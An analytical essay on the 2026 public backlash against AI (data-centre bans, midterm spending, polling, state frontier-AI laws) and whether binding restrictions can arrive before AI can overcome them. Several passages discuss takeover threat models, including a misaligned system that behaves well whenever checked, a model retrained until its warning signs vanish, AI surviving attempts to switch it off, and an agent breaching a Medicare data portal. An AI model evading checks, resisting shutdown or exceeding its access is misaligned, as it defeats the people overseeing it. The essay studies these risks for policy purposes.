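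Whether such limits last depends partly on who can lift them. If only voters can reverse a ban, a company can't get round it by winning over a few new council members. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres with 88 per cent of the vote, and only another public vote can reverse the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. A Kansas measure has a similar rule and bars, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

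Moratoriums are easier to undo. A panellist in WilmerHale's *Data Centers And The 2026 Midterms* (2026) expects some officials to replace them with conditions for building, such as benefits tailored to the community. Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

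Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but accepts that many other factors drove the results. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that this was not "the AI election", because AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

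These readings are compatible, since an issue can feature in many campaign advertisements without changing who wins. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went further, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump.

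That is hard to believe of an election held during a war with Iran, with petrol prices up 34 per cent in a year. The economy, healthcare and the war were voters' top priorities in a Gallup poll shortly before the vote (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A Republican technology consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) put the war first and treated the party's ties to technology companies as an extra burden.

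The best evidence for a larger role is an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people who said this might have voted the same way anyway. A better test would compare vote shifts in districts where Democrats campaigned hard against data centres with those in similar districts where they didn't. Even this would be imperfect, because candidates presumably chose the message where they expected it to work.

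What politicians believe about the result may matter more than what caused it. Three weeks before the election, Blair Levin, a former government telecoms official, told Broadband Breakfast that politicians would be persuaded the revolt was real if Sherrod Brown, who made opposition to data centres central to his Senate campaign, won in Ohio and Abbott lost in Texas. Both happened. Legislators who now fear angry voters will act on that fear even if Abbott actually lost because of petrol prices.

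### What campaign money achieved

Two networks with money from the AI industry fought on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

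| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean its money worked better. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against Bores, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him. The attacks may even have helped him at first, since he was nowhere near the front of the race until the network singled him out, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

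Both networks were much less active in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept that found the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future did spend more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

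The industry has also failed to get what it most wants from Congress, a federal law that overrides state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and WilmerHale thinks the new Congress is unlikely to pass a broad override either. This counts against the idea that AI companies can overcome public anger by spending money. However, money may have worked in ways that leave no record, such as when legislators decided not to introduce bills because they feared a well-funded opponent.

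### Why so few people call AI the top problem

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports that only 1 per cent of Americans surveyed in September 2026 gave an answer classed as "advancement of computers/technology" when asked about the country's most important problem. The figure was also 1 per cent in August and below half a per cent from May to July.

The forecasts connected with *AI 2027* are much higher, but they are for dates that haven't arrived. The scenario's figure is 20 per cent for October 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecast is 4 per cent for the same year. At 20 per cent, AI would rank above inflation (13 per cent in September) and immigration (10 per cent), and below only complaints about the government (30 per cent).

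The answers to this question are hard to shift because people usually name only one or two problems. September's answers add up to 133 per cent, or about 1.3 per person. Most people think first of something they deal with every day. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, explains that everyone feels rising prices, while people rarely think about abstract issues such as government debt (Rowland 2026, in *Poll*). A possible AI takeover is more abstract than debt, so people may be even less likely to name it.

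Gallup's category also misses a lot of anger at AI. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might answer "the cost of living", and someone who thinks politicians have sold out to AI companies might answer "the government". A programmer who can't find work might say "unemployment". Only 1 per cent of people gave that last answer in September, but many more Americans worry about jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 48 per cent were very concerned about people being unable to find work, and 50 per cent about AI's role in the economy.

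Other measures also show that AI matters less to voters than older issues do. The Economist put it 29th of 39 election issues in August, although the Wall Street Journal had reported in May that it was rising faster than any other issue on a list of 39.

Low salience matters less when people vote on an issue by itself. Someone who cares most about petrol prices has to choose a senator on that basis, but can also vote against a data centre on the same day without giving up their vote on petrol prices. This helps explain how an issue that 1 per cent of people call the country's biggest problem could win 40 of 41 local votes. It also suggests that national limits will be harder to get, because Americans can't vote directly on federal laws and their representatives have many other issues to worry about.

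### Parliaments and public opinion abroad

Parliaments in most other democracies have barely discussed AI's effect on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of speeches dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were to encourage or invest in AI, 21.8 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 per cent to train workers, and 2.3 per cent to compensate people who lose out.

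Workers exposed to robots have tended to support the radical right, but its speakers mostly describe AI as an opportunity, as conservatives and liberals do. The radical left pushes hardest for restrictions. Parties in government are more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition, after controlling for ideology and country. This may be because parties become more enthusiastic once they are responsible for economic growth. If so, politicians who win by attacking AI may soften their position when they take office.

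Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the AI policies of the major powers, especially the United States, don't match what people want. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary policies, each of which put either innovation or safety first, with the other details varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety first. The preference appeared in every country, though in China it was small enough to be due to chance.

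### What the restrictions restrict

A law can be strict and popular and still do nothing to stop an AI gaining power. It depends on which activity the law limits:

| What the rule limits | Examples | What AI companies or their customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Local data centre bans; Texas's freeze on grid connections | Build elsewhere, and use existing data centres for new work |
| Products | Proposed rules on children's chatbots; Colorado's law on AI in hiring and lending, since repealed and replaced | Sell the same model for other purposes |
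| Workplace use | Chinese rulings against dismissing workers because of AI | Give the work to AI and keep the worker, or pay compensation |
| Training of more capable models | Reporting and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois | Train the model, as long as they report and accept audits |

Limits on where data centres can be built could slow an AI that needs more computing power. But if the invented town had banned the data centre, the company could have run the clinic's system from another state. The town would have lost the tax revenue, and the system could still have taken over the payroll.

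China's limits on dismissals protect workers' incomes better than they protect human control. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes the Hangzhou case and a Beijing arbitration ruling from December 2025. In the Beijing case, a technology company argued that AI was an unforeseeable change that allowed it to end an employee's contract. The arbitrator disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and ordered it to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). Firms can often avoid such payments by using short-term contracts or not replacing people who leave. Even a firm that obeyed the ruling could keep its staff employed and let AI make all its decisions.

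The most relevant laws cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

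None of these laws prohibits a company from training a more powerful model or a council from putting one in charge of its spending. They could still help people find out that something is wrong. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because one person leaks a memo, and legal protection would make such a leak more likely. But a company can report only what it has noticed, so if a misaligned system behaved well whenever anyone was checking, its developer could obey all three laws and have nothing to report.

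The White House accord addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that found these commitments too expensive could abandon them and risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

Australia's case shows why quick reporting matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, officials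 might have heard about the breach in June, though the rule wouldn't have prevented it. Unlike a protest about electricity bills, this anger was at least about something an AI had done wrong.

The American Congress might go further. Hashim expects it to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. This would be the first of these measures that could stop a company from releasing a model. But Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) argues that Congress can investigate and delay but probably can't change AI policy without the president's signature. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats will have 55 senators and 256 representatives. If they all voted together, they would still need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override a veto.

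National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Democrats differ over licensing, liability and taxes. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the pressure to improve voters' daily lives to divide them further. That pressure could also steer them towards cheaper electricity and safer chatbots for children, which are worthwhile aims but would not necessarily hinder a misaligned AI.

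Approval would also help only if the tests worked. Agent-4's developers retrained it until its warning signs disappeared, and a regulator who tested it a week later might well have approved it. A law requiring a human signature, as in the town, wouldn't depend on detecting the system's goals, although people would have to read what they signed. Few protesters are asking for a rule like this, perhaps because a missing signature is much less visible than a data centre.

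Public anger may also fade before it produces any such law. Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, recalls that Americans widely feared automation in the early 1960s, when unemployment was high. The fear led to a presidential commission, whose recommendations included income guarantees and government jobs. Then unemployment fell, and the future people had feared didn't arrive. If AI causes few job losses for several years, today's anger could fade too, even if AI systems are gaining authority in the meantime.

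### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Opposition has sometimes stopped a technology for decades. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. It never produced nuclear power, and Austria still has none. On Long Island, New York, a company finished the Shoreham reactor for about $6 billion, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The reactor closed without operating commercially.

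These opponents had several advantages. A nuclear reactor can't run without permission, and there are few enough reactors for opponents to fight them one at a time. Delays are very expensive because the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. People could also refuse nuclear power without giving up much, since they could get the same electricity from coal, gas or rivers. Protest wasn't the only cause of the American industry's troubles, which also came from high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

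Accidents also helped bring about limits on nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany hardened its plans to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with AI, because views on regulating nuclear energy have also responded strongly to perceived risks and dramatic events. A serious AI accident could therefore produce much tougher laws than years of campaigning have.

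Amid public opposition, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. When the EU let member states ban cultivation in 2015, more than half did so. Shoppers gave up little, because the first modified crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, and ordinary maize tasted the same. Meanwhile, American farmers planted modified maize and soya on most of their fields.

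Data centres, like nuclear reactors, are large, expensive and useless without a power connection. The Economist reports that more Americans would be happy to live next to a reactor than next to a data centre. Opponents may therefore be able to block many data centres for a long time.

AI systems themselves are more like the crops, because a country can use them without producing them. European farmers grow very little modified soya, but Europe imports millions of tonnes of it every year to feed animals. Similarly, a country could ban data centres and still let its ministries rely on AI that runs abroad. It would then have even less control over the systems it depended on.

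Giving up AI that people already use would also mean losing much more than Austrians lost by rejecting nuclear power. Those who voted against Zwentendorf didn't have to stop using electricity, but the invented town couldn't close its AI clinic and keep the one-day wait. Opposition is therefore likely to produce the firmest limits on AI where people haven't started to depend on it.

### Rivalry between countries

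Rivalry makes a ban riskier for the country that adopts it. Austria could give up nuclear power without worrying that Hungary would use its own reactors to dominate Austria. The Economist warns that if America gives in to public anger, it could hand China the lead in AI and the military strength that comes with it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future makes a similar argument against regulation.

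Nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power. Millions of people protested against them during the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on building them. Public fear of radioactive fallout did help bring about a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But both countries continued testing underground, where the public was much less likely to notice. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way if it limited large data centres and ignored training that companies could split among smaller ones.

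But rivalry between countries weakens only some kinds of limits. A country loses no military advantage by requiring a person to sign off on council spending, or by letting residents choose a human doctor. Trade pressure didn't force Europe to grow genetically modified crops, even though the United States, Canada and Argentina successfully challenged its delays in approving them at the World Trade Organization. The argument about competition with China doesn't seem to have helped the industry much in local votes, where residents were deciding about their own water and electricity.

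The argument is strongest for limits on training the most capable models, which are also the limits most likely to matter in a gradual takeover. Even there, a race with China gives America a reason to build AI it can control, and a misaligned system would endanger both countries. Both governments could solve this by accepting the same limits, but their citizens aren't demanding it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules on AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

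## Which comes first, effective resistance or an AI that can overcome it?

The same law could stop an AI takeover or make no difference to it, depending on when it takes effect, even if the public is equally angry in both cases. Suppose the state legislature requires a human signature for any spending by the AI in the invented town. If the law takes effect while the council still employs two doctors, the council can enforce it and switch the AI off if it disobeys. If the law takes effect ten years later, only the AI can run the clinic, and the legislators may have drafted the law with its help.

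Even if the public revolted, that might not prevent a takeover, because resistance has to produce a binding restriction before AI can talk people out of resisting, ignore them or survive their attempts to switch it off.

### Why rapid progress might slow itself down

Policy researcher Anton Leicht gives a reason to expect resistance before AI can overcome it. In *Homeostatic AI Progress* (April 2025), Leicht argued that AI development regulates its own speed, much as a body regulates its temperature. More capable AI requires ever more chips, electricity and staff. Leicht expects developers to need investments equal to a sizeable share of a major country's GDP, and thinks investors and governments won't pay that much without proof that AI works in the real economy. Companies therefore have to deploy it widely. People then lose work to it or find it frightening, politicians gain from opposing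 it, and the resulting crackdown slows both deployment and development.

The speed of change matters a great deal in this argument. Leicht contrasts weaving, where machines arrived suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, with farming, which mechanised slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs.

Leicht describes two other constraints that would slow AI development even if the public stayed calm. A research lab that suddenly has to serve hundreds of millions of customers may turn into a slow-moving corporation. It also has to divide its chips between running existing models and developing new ones, and it can't quickly buy enough to avoid that tradeoff, because the supply largely depends on decisions made years earlier.

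In *AI 2027*, the president ignores pleas to regulate AI. Leicht finds this implausible for a president who promised to protect jobs, and expects a rival candidate or a state government to take up the cause if the president won't. Leicht has since argued in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics.

Leicht acknowledges a gap in the argument. If AI systems could greatly speed up AI research by themselves, progress might no longer depend on winning over customers. Leicht doubted this in 2025, partly because many companies already had plenty of good engineers but had not made great progress.

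### A decisive year behind closed doors

*AI 2027* agreed that these brakes are real, but expected the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to take only about a year. It argued that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long, and cited Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. It expected companies to have more freedom to choose what to release, but didn't expect complete secrecy. Max Harms objected that companies would release models as advanced as the scenario's Agent-3 rather than keep them for internal use.

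AI has since been deployed at least as widely as Leicht expected. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, leading AI companies' revenue has exceeded the scenario's prediction. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever. These companies have evidently not relied mainly on private demonstrations to raise money. The backlash has also begun, most visibly against data centres.

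But the public has seen much less of what companies do with their newest models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone don't clearly show the acceleration. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

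This supports the *AI 2027* reply more than wide deployment undermines it. A company can sell one generation of AI to the public while using the next for its own research, so the public reacts to the older one. People can also overlook AI products that are already on sale. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the year's biggest advances were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use.

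METR's findings also weaken Leicht's argument about chips. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from a faster increase in the computing power used for training, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Opponents of data centres can do little about this in the short run. Leicht told the podcast publisher 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A project that voters blocked in November 2026 would therefore have opened between May and November 2028, too late for blocking it to make a difference if the decisive year is 2027.

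Outsiders did get a warning, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to invite METR in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly called for a slowdown in September, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump opposed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He also admits that Anthropic redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check.

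### How unlikely shocks add up

AI progress could also slow for reasons that have little to do with public anger. The *AI 2027* writers give the example of a market crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario by Yitzi, has all three happen and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. On the same assumptions, the chance of all three happening is only 2.7 per cent.

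The shocks probably aren't independent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could easily crash the market. If war and a crash always happened together but unrest was independent of both, the chance of at least one shock would fall to 51 per cent. If all three always happened together, it would be 30 per cent.

These figures are stronger evidence that something will delay AI than that the public will. If the shocks are independent, more than half of the cases in which something goes wrong involve no unrest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the AI 2027 scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. The scenario follows the most likely year, but several of the writers thought AI would more likely than not take longer.

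A shock may also cause very little delay. One critic of the scenario estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15 to 17 per cent or more. But the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 17 per cent setback would delay AI by about six weeks. A deep recession would delay it more, though it could also bring job losses forward and so hasten laws restricting AI. War might delay AI too, and it might also delay the laws, because governments would be afraid to hold back a military technology.

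### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

By the time a government decided to act, it might no longer be able to. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a plan in which countries ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other's compliance. He then lists what could make the plan unworkable.

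Chips could spread, through smuggling or ordinary sales, to places where nobody can track them. Training could come to need so few chips that a small, hidden group of them was enough. Somebody could also build a dangerous model before training was banned. Governments would then have to control the model's use, which is much harder because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even if a country deleted the model, it couldn't prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

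Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one, 100 of the same chips could train it in the same time. Even if the public were furious and the government willing to act, a country could then have no practical way to find the people training the model.

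Barnett also argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people will see more clearly what they lose by restraining it. They may come to support further development because AI does dangerous work, produces medical breakthroughs or keeps them company, or because companies promise that it will. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse might counteract this support, but does not estimate which effect would be stronger. American opinion suggests that the harms, or the fear of them, have had the stronger effect so far.

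Barnett treats dependence and public support as a single problem, but a country can have one without the other. People in the invented town could come to hate the clinic's AI and still be unable to manage without it. Polls would then look encouraging to anyone hoping for resistance, even as practical ways to resist disappeared.

Under Barnett's plan, people would give up less by acting, because they could keep using existing systems. The town could keep its one-day wait while the law stopped companies from training anything more powerful. This makes restraint much easier to combine with prosperity, and it might win votes from people who like the AI they already have. But the plan works only if the existing systems are safe, because the law would leave the clinic's system running even if it were already misaligned and highly capable.

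Barnett considers AI companies' political influence reversible and dependence on AI difficult to reverse. Discoveries that make training cheaper, and the existence of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to undo. Angry voters could remove politicians who took AI companies' money, but they couldn't erase the knowledge of how to train a model. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends tracking chips and preparing for inspections now, before there is agreement that restraint is necessary.

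### When AI might no longer need people's tolerance

Forecasts of powerful AI differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report influenced them most.

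The experts surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a much longer wait. The survey asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

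Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could outdo every AI researcher before it could do every lawyer's job, and the institute's definition excludes systems that aren't on sale. But Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything directly contradicts a median of 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the new survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. That makes the dates they gave for later advances look too late, though AI that does well on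 a test is still some way from being able to replace every office worker.

The faster forecasts have changed a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the group behind *AI 2027* moved its date for superintelligence to 2034 in an update from December 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. The large change came less than three months later, after an acceleration that even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 per cent chance. Forecasts that can change this much in three months are a poor basis for deciding that there is time to wait, or that it is already too late.

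AI would still need people's tolerance after reaching any of these milestones. A superhuman researcher in a data centre, for example, depends on people for electricity and repairs. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a much later milestone, at which AI could maintain and expand itself even if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, because cheap, durable robots with good hands are so hard to build.

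Cotra also describes an intermediate stage in which AI relies on human workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, much like the construction workers in *AI 2027*. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, but that it would require tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. If Lee is right, a mass strike could stop such an AI long after it no longer needed its developers. But the AI could also pay those workers well and ignore everyone else.

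Others worry about losing control much sooner. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland, who fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

### Two clocks

A few months could decide whether effective resistance comes before an AI that can overcome it. Suppose that, starting in December 2026, Congress takes 12 months to pass a law that lets a regulator stop dangerous AI, and the regulator takes another 12 months to start work. Suppose also that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in nine months, in line with one of Lifland and colleagues' simpler models, and that 12 months later AI no longer needs people's tolerance. Apart from the nine months, these durations are invented. In this example, AI stops needing tolerance in September 2028, three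 months before the regulator starts work.

| What changes | Months until the law works | Months until AI needs no tolerance | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 21 | AI, by 3 months |
| An accident makes Congress act six months sooner | 18 | 21 | The law, by 3 months |
| A temporary pause delays AI by four months | 24 | 25 | The law, by 1 month |
| The superhuman researcher arrives in June 2028 | 24 | 30 | The law, by 6 months |
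| Vetoes delay the law until a new president signs it in February 2029 | 38 | 21 | AI, by 17 months |
| AI reaches the institute's milestone in mid-2050, and needs no tolerance a year later | 24 | About 294 | The law, by more than 22 years |

The June 2028 date is plausible, since another of Lifland and colleagues' methods gives mid-2028. Even a pause too short to solve alignment could reverse the outcome by giving a regulator time to start work.

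The changes in the table look more decisive than they would be in practice, because nobody knows either date exactly. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 12 months, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the law has about a 43 per cent chance of coming first in the opening case. Passing it six months sooner is worthwhile, but raises the chance only to about 57 per cent.

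The law's supporters can't rely on an accident to speed it up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance in any two years would be only about 8 per cent, though it would presumably grow as AI became more capable.

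Congress could also slow state regulation of AI. A federal bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. That would prevent states from strengthening their safety rules for the most capable systems during the period when Lifland and colleagues expect those rules to matter most.

The timing of AI and the timing of the law affect each other. If AI arrives six months sooner and puts people out of work six months sooner, the law may also come sooner, and the order may not change. This is the core of Leicht's argument. But faster research inside a company puts few voters out of work, so it can bring AI forward without bringing the law forward. Backlash is therefore less effective when companies use their best systems mainly to build better ones than when progress shows up in people's lives. Resisting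 AI before it arrives could help, but people would have to act on forecasts that keep changing.

If an AI that can overcome resistance is slow to arrive, as in the institute's median forecast, legislators have plenty of time to pass a law, but the law also has to last. A law that took effect in December 2028 would have to survive five presidential elections before 2050, while people became more dependent on AI and perhaps less afraid of it.
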